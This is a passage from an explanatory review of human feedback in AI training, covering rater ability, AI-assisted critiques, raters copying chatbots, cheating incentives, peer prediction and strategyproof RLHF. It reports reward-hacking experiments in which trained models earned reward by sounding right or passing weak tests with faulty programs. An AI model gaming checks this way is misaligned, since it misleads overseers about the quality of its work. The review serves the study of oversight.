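| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort does not explain the change. If the results are sound, people reached the limit of what they could check in the time available.

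The reading results are in doubt because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the model largely could not see the stories during training. A model that cannot see the story can earn reward only by sounding right. They repeated one setting with a corrected set-up and found no support for the original claim.

The programming result has a different weakness, because the reward did not come from people. In a pilot, raters had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The experiment shows what can happen when a model trains against a weak check, but it does not show that a model would discover the weakness from human ratings.

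### What an assistant should show

AI assistance could make the check stronger. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using the practical task of judging whether single sentences from Gemini models' answers were accurate. Their AI fact-checker searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Individual raters from Prolific were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

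The researchers first divided the sentences between the AI fact-checker and the human raters. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

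They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 hard sentences, the results depended on whether its verdict was right:

- Without help, individual raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong.
- With only search results and quotations, they were right 79.3% and 64.0% of the time. The first gain was statistically significant and the second was not.
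- With the AI's reasoning and verdict as well, they reached 84% to 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

The only help that significantly raised overall accuracy was showing raters search results and quotations. A very short form of debate, in which raters saw a pair of AI arguments for opposite verdicts, neither helped nor misled them much, perhaps because raters skipped the long text. In a follow-up with more raters per sentence, combining the AI's confident verdicts with the verdicts of people who saw quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because many of the raters could have done the task before.

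Quotations probably help because raters can compare the right source with the sentence even if they would not have found that source themselves. But they have to understand the source. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers could search the whole web, but many could not tell what a legal or surgical source implied for the question.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than those working alone.

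### AI critiques and weaker raters

A critique is an AI-written account of what is wrong with an output. It can help a rater notice a fault they would have missed, but it is also an argument for a conclusion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. Jain and colleagues summarise the results for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code: it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone.

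AI advice can also make raters' errors more alike. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions. Those who saw a language model's suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Models scored much higher when graded against these labels than against labels from people working alone. If a developer has people approve a model's labels and then tests the model against the approved labels, the test partly compares the model with itself.

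*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a machine learning paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One rated paper cannot establish a pattern, but if a shared critique does bring ratings together, all the raters will share any error in it.

A wrong critique should usually mislead a weaker rater more. Suppose an AI critic falsely claims that the bleeding warning in the ibuprofen example is out of date. The pharmacist knows enough to reject this if he is paying attention. The schoolteacher has no knowledge to check it against, so if the critic is usually right, it is sensible for her to believe it.

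What protects the pharmacist is that he defers less. Let *a* be a rater's accuracy alone, *m* the critic's accuracy, and *d* the share of questions on which the rater simply adopts the critic's view. If deference is equally likely on every question, overall accuracy is

$$(1-d)\,a + d\,m$$

When the critique is wrong, *m* is zero and accuracy falls to (1 − *d*)*a*, assuming the rater's errors are unrelated to the critic's.

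| Rater | Accuracy alone | Share of questions on which they defer | Accuracy when the critique is wrong | Overall accuracy with a critic who is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 80% | 12% | 72% |
| Stronger, defers little | 90% | 20% | 72% | 87% |
| Stronger, defers as much | 90% | 80% | 18% | 78% |

Wrong critiques lower the weaker rater's accuracy by 48 percentage points, and that of the stronger rater who defers little by only 18. But a strong rater who defers as often as the weak one loses 72 points, because the strong rater's accuracy was higher to begin with. The last column shows that even frequent deference helps the weaker rater on average, while any deference to this critic makes the stronger rater less accurate.

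No experiment has yet tested the comparison directly by giving weak and strong raters the same wrong critiques. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that their evaluators did not vary in ability. The closest evidence is from a Google DeepMind study, in which the AI's verdicts became harmful overall once raters had practised. This fits the formula, since on the hard sentences the assistant was right 60.5% of the time and the practised raters were probably much more accurate. A 2024 review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found a similar pattern. People and AI together typically did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

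A developer therefore cannot choose one form of assistance for everybody. Verdicts may be the best help for people who know very little, though they make those people depend on the assistant, while more capable raters may do better with evidence alone or no help. The developer would also have to measure each rater's ability again as it improves. Assistance can also make raters less accurate when the assistant and the system under review fail on the same items. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues described earlier, committees did worse with Sonnet's help on items that Sonnet had got wrong.

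### Critiques that are right for the wrong reason

A rater can reject a bad answer because of a fault that isn't there. If training rewards a critic whenever the rater reaches the right verdict, the critic gets the same reward for inventing a fault as for finding a real one. Most studies of oversight record only the verdict, so they cannot detect this.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions, some of them flawed, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. In most of the datasets, experts have marked or described the errors. Researchers can therefore test separately whether a critic notices that a solution is flawed and whether it identifies the actual flaw.

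On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model explained the fault in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%. Low agreement between the experts suggests that some of the faults were ambiguous. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, which may have favoured certain styles of explanation.

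The datasets also show that it is getting harder to find experts who outperform the models, which sandwiching requires. On medical questions chosen to be hard for models, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. The clinicians who wrote the reference answers together might have scored higher. But once a model matches the best available experts, nobody can mark the non-experts' work, so researchers have to have them supervise a weaker model instead. Recchia and colleagues recommend their datasets for such experiments, with a still weaker model as the judge. These experiments can compare oversight methods, but an AI judge may not share the biases of the people it replaces.

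## Careless raters and answers written by AI

Some raters get questions wrong that they could have got right, because they skim, guess, click the longer answer or paste in a chatbot's verdict. In the ibuprofen example, the pharmacist made too little effort, while the schoolteacher lacked competence.

A developer can tell the pharmacist from the teacher by changing the incentives. If both get more time, or learn that someone will check their work, the pharmacist's answers should improve but the teacher's should not. Very easy questions also help. Anyone who reads both answers will notice if one is about the wrong drug, so the teacher would get that question right and the pharmacist might not.

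Chatbots have made low effort harder to detect. Raters who skipped the work used to leave signs, such as random choices or gibberish. Now they can paste the task into a chatbot and submit a plausible verdict with fluent reasons in a few seconds.

### Measured rates of AI use

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI to write their answers. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts from summaries that people had written for an earlier study. Of 46 new summaries, the classifier labelled 21 (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) when it had to be 98% sure. Keystroke records gave the labels some support, since workers had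 typed five of the summaries without pasting and the classifier labelled all five as human. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%. Summarising is also an unusually easy task to hand to a chatbot.

More recent estimates of AI use vary widely by platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy, and looked for AI use in records of typing, pasting and tab switching. Their estimates ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They paid about $15 an hour on both platforms and accepted only people with approval ratings above 98%, so neither explains the gap.

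Asking people not to use AI may help on a platform where few people use it. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, which lowered the quality of the data, perhaps because some people who could no longer paste put in no more effort than before. They could not confirm which answers came from AI, and their definition of AI use includes people who wrote their own answer and had a chatbot fix the grammar.

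*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 reported seeing AI-written ones. This doesn't show what share of the answers were AI-written. The figure may also be too high, because people worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part, or too low, because some researchers may have missed AI-written answers. Among those with over five years' experience, 60% had seen them.

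The 44 researchers mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast completion to identify answers written by AI, and only five used detection software. More than half (56.8%) excluded suspect answers, a quarter set them aside for separate analysis, and 13.6% kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

All these figures are for written answers. None of the three studies measured how often raters copy an AI's verdict when they compare two responses. Raters record that choice with a single click, so there is no text to analyse.

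### Reports from commercial AI training

The evidence from companies that train AI models is mostly anecdotal. In 2025, *Inc.* magazine reported that spam had overrun a programme in which Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data, was supposed to have experts train Google's models. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 described contributors submitting gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. A former manager said the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team, and that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients asked for. Scale AI disputed the story and said it removed spam before anything reached customers. Landymore's account gives no figure for the share of submissions that were spam.

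For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that employers often dismissed them for it. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Contractors who review others' work are told in an internal document not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell raters what made them suspicious. Mercor, which hired two of the three, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted sometimes choosing at random without looking and at other times engaging in sabotage, which is dishonest.

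Raters who use AI are hard to catch when their reviewers come from the same pool. In passages of a *New Scientist* report that Infrapink and others reposted on a discussion forum, a worker called Alice describes telling a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Another, called Bob, used AI against the rules on Scale AI's platform Outlier, which then promoted him to a role that included catching others who did the same.

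These accounts are good evidence that some raters use AI on commercial projects and that some of them are not caught. They don't show how common this is, because people who talk to journalists about cheating are not a random sample, and employers dismiss only the raters they catch.

### Pay and working conditions

Low pay and unpaid work give many raters good reason to hurry. For *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, interviewed over 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. One, a student in Brighton called John, started at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged at most $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier contractors estimated that, counting all unpaid work, they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5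 in the United States and $7 in Germany.

Time limits can penalise careful raters. When an Outlier task takes longer than planned, workers can abandon it or continue at a lower rate of pay, and on some projects they get nothing if the extra time also runs out. One worker spent two hours reworking a document and fixed one of the two problems the system had flagged, but faced losing all payment for not finding the other in time. Under rules like these, a rater who stops to look up a drug interaction may earn less per hour than one who guesses.

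The supply of work is also irregular. Some contractors stay up all night to claim tasks before others do, and some wait weeks for an assignment. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, also covers low wages, unpaid training, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training. The last two problems could make even a diligent rater less accurate.

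Better conditions would plausibly produce more careful labels, but these reports do not compare the labels of better-paid and worse-paid raters. Xu and Malkin's study found a large difference between platforms at the same rate of pay, which suggests that pay is only part of the explanation.

### The trade in rater accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in Outlier accounts, which exists because Outlier pays more for the same work in rich countries. Someone in Spain, for example, opens an account with their identity document and phone number. A worker in Kenya then uses the account through a residential proxy, which makes the worker's internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. The worker may buy the account or share the earnings with its owner. When the reporters posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings, one worker replied that a Canadian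 owner already gave him 50%.

The reporters also tried to buy an account. They paid $70, then another $30 for software that would supposedly avoid fraud checks. The seller then demanded $50 more without handing anything over, so some of the offers to sell accounts are scams. Outlier told the reporters that it verifies identities and investigates suspicious accounts, but did not say whether it can be certain that the registered person does the work.

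When people work on someone else's account, the developer doesn't know who is judging. These workers may be careful and skilled, and one told the reporters that good work keeps an account from being suspended. But the ratings from a nurse's account may come from someone with no medical training. A single group may also control many accounts. One man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If the same few people or the same chatbot answer through 40 accounts, the developer will mistake their shared errors for the independent judgments of 40 raters.

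### How copied AI verdicts distort training

Raters who secretly copy a chatbot make the same mistakes as each other, so they can do more damage than raters who choose at random. This can happen even though a chatbot's judgments are often more accurate than random choices, and may be more accurate than a tired rater's. Developers sometimes use AI judges openly because of this accuracy.

In the earlier group, 70% of raters are careful and the other 30% don't judge the answers. Suppose 60% of the careful raters pick the better answer in a pair. If the careless raters choose at random, the better answer gets 57% of all votes. If they all copy a chatbot that prefers the worse answer, the better one gets only 42%, and the reward model learns the wrong order. This happens whenever the chatbot prefers the worse answer and fewer than about 71% of careful raters pick the better one. As with other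 shared errors, adding raters would not help, and reliability estimates may even give the copiers extra weight.

Raters who copy a chatbot's verdicts also feed its biases back into training. Suppose the chatbot overrates confident answers. These raters will mark confident answers as better, the reward model will learn to score them higher, and training will make the next chatbot more confident. If raters then consult that chatbot, the cycle continues. Random labels weaken the signal from careful raters, but they don't push the reward model toward a particular kind of answer.

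When a rater copies a chatbot's verdict, the label is useful if the chatbot judged the pair correctly. But the developer could have bought that verdict directly for much less, and would then know not to treat it as a human check. Human labels are most valuable on the pairs the chatbot gets wrong, which is where copied verdicts do harm.

### When skipping the work pays

A simple calculation shows why checks often fail to deter this. It follows a model of crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, which Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply to the training of AI systems. In Becker's model, a person breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. For a rater who cares only about money, cheating stops paying when

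$$\text{penalty} > \frac{\text{saving per task}}{\text{share of tasks checked} \times \text{share of cheats a check catches}}$$

Suppose a rater saves $2 worth of time by skipping the work on a task. The company checks 5% of tasks, and a check catches cheating half the time. The chance of getting caught on any one task is 2.5%, so the penalty must exceed $2 / 0.025, or $80, to deter cheating. If AI-written text reduces the catch rate from 50% to 10%, the penalty must exceed $400.

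| Tasks checked | Cheats that a check catches | Chance of getting caught per task | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | $80 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | $400 |
| 25% | 10% | 2.5% | $80 |

The $400 is also the value of the time a rater saves by cheating on 200 tasks, and a rater who always cheats gets caught once in 200 tasks on average. The last row shows that a company could keep the penalty at $80 by checking five times as many tasks.

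False accusations weaken deterrence further, because honest raters risk the penalty too. If a check catches 10% of cheats but also flags 5% of honest work, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by only 0.25 percentage points per task, so the penalty must exceed $800 to deter it.

Few companies can impose a penalty of that size on a gig worker. Refusing to pay for the task costs the worker a few dollars, and closing the account costs them their future earnings from it, which may be small if the work is irregular. John earned at most $540 for 36 paid hours over three months, so losing his account would cost him $400 only if he expected to keep working at that pace for more than two months. Someone who can buy a replacement account for $100 may lose little more than that. Raters with better and steadier work would have more to lose and less reason to rush.

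Larger penalties can also reduce checking. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, reviewers respond to incentives too. Suppose a reviewer earns $20 for each cheat caught, each check takes $1 worth of time, and every check of a cheat succeeds. Checking is then worth the reviewer's time only when more than 5% of raters cheat. Doubling the penalty makes raters more careful at first, but then reviewers find too few cheats and check less, until cheating is worthwhile again. When the incentives balance, 5% of raters still cheat and reviewers check half as often as before. The researchers find that this balance is generally unstable, so behaviour may keep shifting. A company can avoid the problem by paying reviewers to check a fixed share of tasks, whatever they find.

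### Hidden test questions

The usual way to check raters' work is to hide test questions among the real ones:

1. The developer collects questions with known answers that any attentive rater should get right.
2. Software mixes them in with ordinary tasks, so that raters cannot tell which is which.
3. The developer compares each rater's accuracy on the hidden questions with a threshold, then retrains or removes those who fall below it.

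Suppose a test has 20 questions with two options each, and raters need 15 right to pass. Someone who guesses at random passes about 2% of the time. If the questions are easy and a careful rater has a 95% chance of getting each one right, that rater almost always passes. If the questions are harder and the chance falls to 80%, about a fifth of careful raters fail. So tests of effort should be easy, or they will also remove diligent people who lack expertise.

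Raters who copy a chatbot's answers can pass a test made of easy questions. If the chatbot's accuracy on the test is 95%, they pass as often as careful raters. The developer needs questions that attentive people get right and chatbots get wrong, and these become scarcer as models improve. The test must also resemble the real work closely enough that raters can't tell when they are being tested and make an effort only then.

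Some checks target AI use specifically. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including questions and instructions aimed at AI. When they tested AI agents that can fill in web pages on their own, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. This behavior could expose raters who hand over the whole task without reading it, but not someone like Alice, who edits her requests to avoid detection. Keystroke records also reveal little when raters answer by clicking.

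### Peer prediction

Peer prediction does not need known answers. It pays raters according to how well their answers predict those of other raters, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, build on a version called correlated agreement. For questions with two options, it works as follows:

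1. Choose a question that the rater answered, and a second rater who answered it too.
2. Add a point if they gave the same answer.
3. Choose a different question that the second rater answered.
4. Subtract a point if the first rater's answer to the original question matches the second rater's answer to the different one.
5. Repeat this many times and pay the rater in proportion to the average.

The fourth step removes the reward for agreement that has nothing to do with the question. Two raters who always click answer A agree on every question, but their answers also match across different questions, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two raters who answer by coin toss match half the time in both cases, so they score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

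Suppose A and B are each the better answer half of the time, and careful raters are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two careful raters agree on the same question with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and their answers to different questions match half of the time, so their expected score is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If careful work costs a rater $2 more per task than guessing, each point must pay at least $2 / 0.18, or about $11, to make careful work worthwhile. The payment has to depend on many tasks, because the score is noisy. Even after 100 tasks, a careful rater's average score would typically differ from 0.18 by about 0.07.

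This scheme fails when enough raters copy the same chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is right 70% of the time and gives everyone the same verdict. Two raters who copy it always agree on the same question but match across different questions only half the time, so they score 0.50, nearly three times the score of two careful raters. A copier paired with a careful rater scores 0.12. If more than about 14% of the other raters copy the chatbot, a rater scores higher by copying it too than by judging carefully, and also saves time.

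The same weakness exists without AI. Two raters who always pick the longer answer also score 0.50 if A and B are equally likely to be longer. Peer prediction rewards any signal that raters share and that varies from question to question, whether from careful judgement or a shortcut.

### Correcting for a shared chatbot

Zhang and colleagues correct for raters who copy a chatbot's answers by having the developer ask a chatbot the same questions. Raters gain a point when they agree on the same question and lose a point when their answers to two different questions match. The scoring compares only questions on which the developer's chatbot gave the same answer. If it chose A on both questions, raters who copied it will have chosen A on both too, so they lose the point they gained.

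| Pair of raters | Simple peer prediction | After correcting for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Both toss coins | 0 | 0 |
| One careful, one copying the chatbot | 0.12 | 0 |
| Both copying the chatbot | 0.50 | 0 |

Careful raters keep most of their score because they still agree about which of the chatbot's verdicts are wrong. The correction therefore rewards people for knowledge the developer could not have gotten from the chatbot.

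A chatbot doesn't always give the same verdict on the same question. If it gives its usual verdict on 90% of requests, two copiers in the example would still score about 0.12 after the correction, compared with 0.16 for two careful raters. The researchers found a similar pattern when they generated labels with five language models. Sampling the same model that the cheats used left some agreement between them, but generally less than remained between human raters. The correction often worked much less well when the developer sampled a different model.

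The researchers then tested how well the scores identified cheats in three sets of labels for social media comments and in MultiPref, the set of comparisons between AI answers that earlier sections describe. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common label. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the raters. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

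| Labels | Simple peer prediction | Dawid–Skene | Corrected peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The correction made little difference on the comment dataset but a large one on the preference dataset, which is the closest to RLHF. On the preference dataset, GPT-4's labels were more strongly related to a person's labels than two experts' labels were to each other, so a rater who copied GPT-4 could look skilled. In the worst tenth of trials on that dataset, simple peer prediction scored 0.43 or lower, meaning the cheats looked more reliable than the original raters. The corresponding figure for the corrected version was 0.77. The developer also doesn't have to put every question to the chatbot, since sampling half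 of them was enough to beat simple peer prediction in nearly all the cases tested.

These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the method. The researchers used GPT-4 both to simulate the cheats and to apply the correction. Real raters use many models, so a developer would have to guess which ones or sample several. The researchers also treated all the original raters as honest, though some may have been careless or used AI themselves.

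The scheme becomes less useful as chatbots improve. If the chatbot in the example were right 95% of the time, two careful raters would score only 0.03 points after the correction, because they would have little to add. Each point would then have to be worth almost $60 to repay $2 of effort, and a rater's pay would depend mostly on luck.

The correction also doesn't remove errors that careful people share. Two schoolteachers who both believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would earn points for agreeing, as long as the chatbot did not share their belief. The researchers' guarantee under realistic conditions covers only raters who, on each question, either report their own judgement or ignore it. The researchers prove that a rater who instead combines their own judgement with the chatbot's answer, using a rule that other raters also follow, can sometimes score higher than by reporting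 honestly. They suggest that detecting this strategy may require checking a substantial number of answers against the truth.

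## Raters who misreport on purpose

Payment can give a rater who only wants money a reason to judge carefully, but it has less effect on one who cares about what the model learns. In the ibuprofen example, the nurse thought the model had become too cautious, so she voted against a warning she knew was right. She did want a chatbot with somewhat fewer warnings, but she exaggerated that preference to gain influence. A saboteur might cast the same vote to make the model dangerous. The physiotherapist also cast it, but he was truthfully reporting which answer pleased him.

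Only the nurse and the saboteur misreport. The nurse would stop if she gained nothing by lying, so a developer can try to combine votes in a way that removes the gain. The saboteur will lie under any rules, so the developer has to limit the damage. Neither approach helps with the physiotherapist, who is already honest.

There is little evidence on how often real raters misreport on purpose. One contractor who spoke to Cox admitted to sabotage, but most research on the subject is mathematical or uses simulated liars.

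### How a false vote gains influence

Ordinary RLHF gives raters reasons to lie, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, because the reward model roughly follows the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, 45% prefer B to A, and everyone thinks C is the worst. B's supporters can win by claiming that C is better than A:

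| | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | C's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 77.5% | 72.5% | 0% |
| B's supporters vote for C over A | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% |

The lie does B's supporters no harm as long as C doesn't come first. Not all of them need to lie, since B wins if just over 10% of all raters lie about A and C.

Raters can also exaggerate how strongly they feel, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that RLHF with anonymous labels is vulnerable to this. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who prefers A by 1 point picks it 73% of the time. If another rater prefers B by 1.5 points, and so picks A 18% of the time, A wins 46% of their combined votes and the reward model favours B. But if the first rater picks A every time, A wins 59% and the reward model favours A. The first rater's labels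 then look the same as those of someone with a strong preference for A.

### A model of strategic raters

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters like the nurse mathematically. In their model:

- Each rater has their own reward function, which adds up features of an answer, such as its length or number of warnings, with a weight for each. The training algorithm knows the features but not the weights.
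- Each rater compares a fixed set of pairs. An honest rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their true weights, and a strategic rater follows it with false ones.
- Raters care about how the trained model behaves, and the reward model matters to them only as a means to that.
- The best possible model is the one that gives raters the highest average reward by their true weights. Economists call this average social welfare.

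A training method is strategyproof if honest voting is always at least as good for a rater as lying, whatever the other raters do.

Existing methods fail this test even with two raters. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A is worth 1 point in total and B is worth 0.75, so a method that adds up the raters' rewards chooses A. The first rater can make B win by claiming to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A then appears to be worth nothing to them, and its total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75. The lie raises the first rater's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against a method that maximizes the reward of the least satisfied rater.

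### How much harm one liar can do

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost worthless to everyone else. Suppose nine of ten raters each get 1 point from answer A and nothing from B, while the tenth gets nothing from A and 0.01 points from B. A is the better choice, with a total of 9 points against 0.01.

Now suppose B is full of emoji, which none of the raters care about. The tenth rater claims to love emoji so much that B seems to be worth 10 points to them. The method adds up the reported rewards, gets 10 for B and 9 for A, and trains the model to give B. The liar gains a hundredth of a point, and the others lose all the value they would have gotten from A. More data would not help, because the method has learned exactly what the liar reported.

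The example follows a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues about a method that estimates each rater's rewards separately and then maximises their sum. The example works only if the honest raters' preferences are weak compared with the strongest preference the method accepts. If the method capped each rater's preference between two answers at 1 point, the liar could add only 1 point to B, and A would still win easily. Pooling everyone's votes in one reward model also limits this lie, since one rater in ten supplies only a tenth of the votes, but it allows the lie about A and C described above.

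### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method under which raters never gain by lying must sometimes give poor results. With *k* raters, such a method in some cases achieves no more than about 1/*k* of the best possible social welfare, which is 10% for ten raters.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections from the 1970s. Under that theorem, if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and never rewards a voter for lying, it must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite. The argument goes as follows:

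1. Take any election and turn each candidate into an answer and each voter into a rater.
2. Give each rater a reward of 1 for their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and almost nothing for the rest.
3. Train a model on the raters' votes, and elect the candidate whose answer the model gives. If the training method is strategyproof, so is this election.
4. By the theorem, the method must therefore either obey one rater or never choose more than two of the answers.

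A method that obeys a single rater can do badly. Suppose that rater values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The method chooses A, for a total of about 1 point, when B would have given 9.99. A method that can only choose between A and B also does badly whenever everyone wants C.

Choosing one person at random and following their preference gives nobody a reason to lie, but it can please far fewer people than another option would. Suppose each of ten people has a favourite dish that nobody else will eat, and all ten like pizza almost as much as their favourite. Serving everyone the favourite of one randomly chosen person pleases only that person, when pizza would have pleased all ten.

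These are worst cases, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less. The result also covers only methods without payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment rules that other researchers have designed for RLHF, based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which participants pay for the loss that their reports cause to everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and it seems very unlikely that a company would charge its raters for having unusual opinions.

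### Mean and median with three raters

Under stronger assumptions, a method can be strategyproof and still give good results, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one that uses the median. Suppose three raters report how much they value medical warnings, with positive numbers meaning more warnings and negative numbers meaning fewer. Two raters report 1 and 2. The third is the nurse, whose true value is −1 but who might report −6.

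| The nurse reports | Mean of the three reports | Median of the three reports |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 (more warnings) | 1 (more warnings) |
| −6 | −1 (fewer warnings) | 1 (more warnings) |

The lie gets the nurse what she wants if the developer uses the mean, but achieves nothing if the developer uses the median. When the median goes against her, a more extreme report does not change which number is in the middle, and when it already has the sign she wants, she has no reason to lie.

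A method that ignores exaggeration, as the median does, also ignores strong feelings that are real. The second row could equally describe a nurse who honestly values warnings at −6. In that case, if warnings were added, the other two raters would gain 3 points between them and she would lose 6, so the mean would be right and the median wrong.

### The pessimistic median algorithm

Real raters report choices, not numbers, so the algorithm has to estimate each person's weights:

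1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons.
2. Around each rater's estimated weights, mark out the range in which the true weights probably lie.
3. For every combination of weights within those ranges, take the median for each feature.
4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The last step, the pessimistic part, stops the algorithm from choosing behaviour that looks good only because raters judged few examples of it.

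The algorithm relies heavily on the assumptions that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the trained model can change each feature independently. It pushes each feature as high or as low as possible, depending on the sign of its median weight, so in effect the raters take a majority vote on each feature. The independence assumption is unrealistic for language models because, for example, adding a warning also makes an answer longer. Even if features were independent, two raters could still trade votes, with each supporting the other's favourite feature.

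If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, a rater could never gain by lying. Estimates from limited data can have the wrong sign, which leaves some incentive to lie. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The limit is higher for a rater whose comparisons leave out some kinds of behaviour that the model could learn. Some raters may still exaggerate their weights, but in the researchers' model this does no harm as long as the signs are right, and it can protect against estimation errors.

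With *d* features, the gap between the trained model's social welfare and the best possible is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + c\,k\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *c* is a constant and *κ* is larger when some rater's comparisons tell the algorithm little about the best behaviour. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second is the cost of limited data, and it grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, each rater has to judge about four times as many pairs to keep the second term from growing, which means about eight times as many judgements in total.

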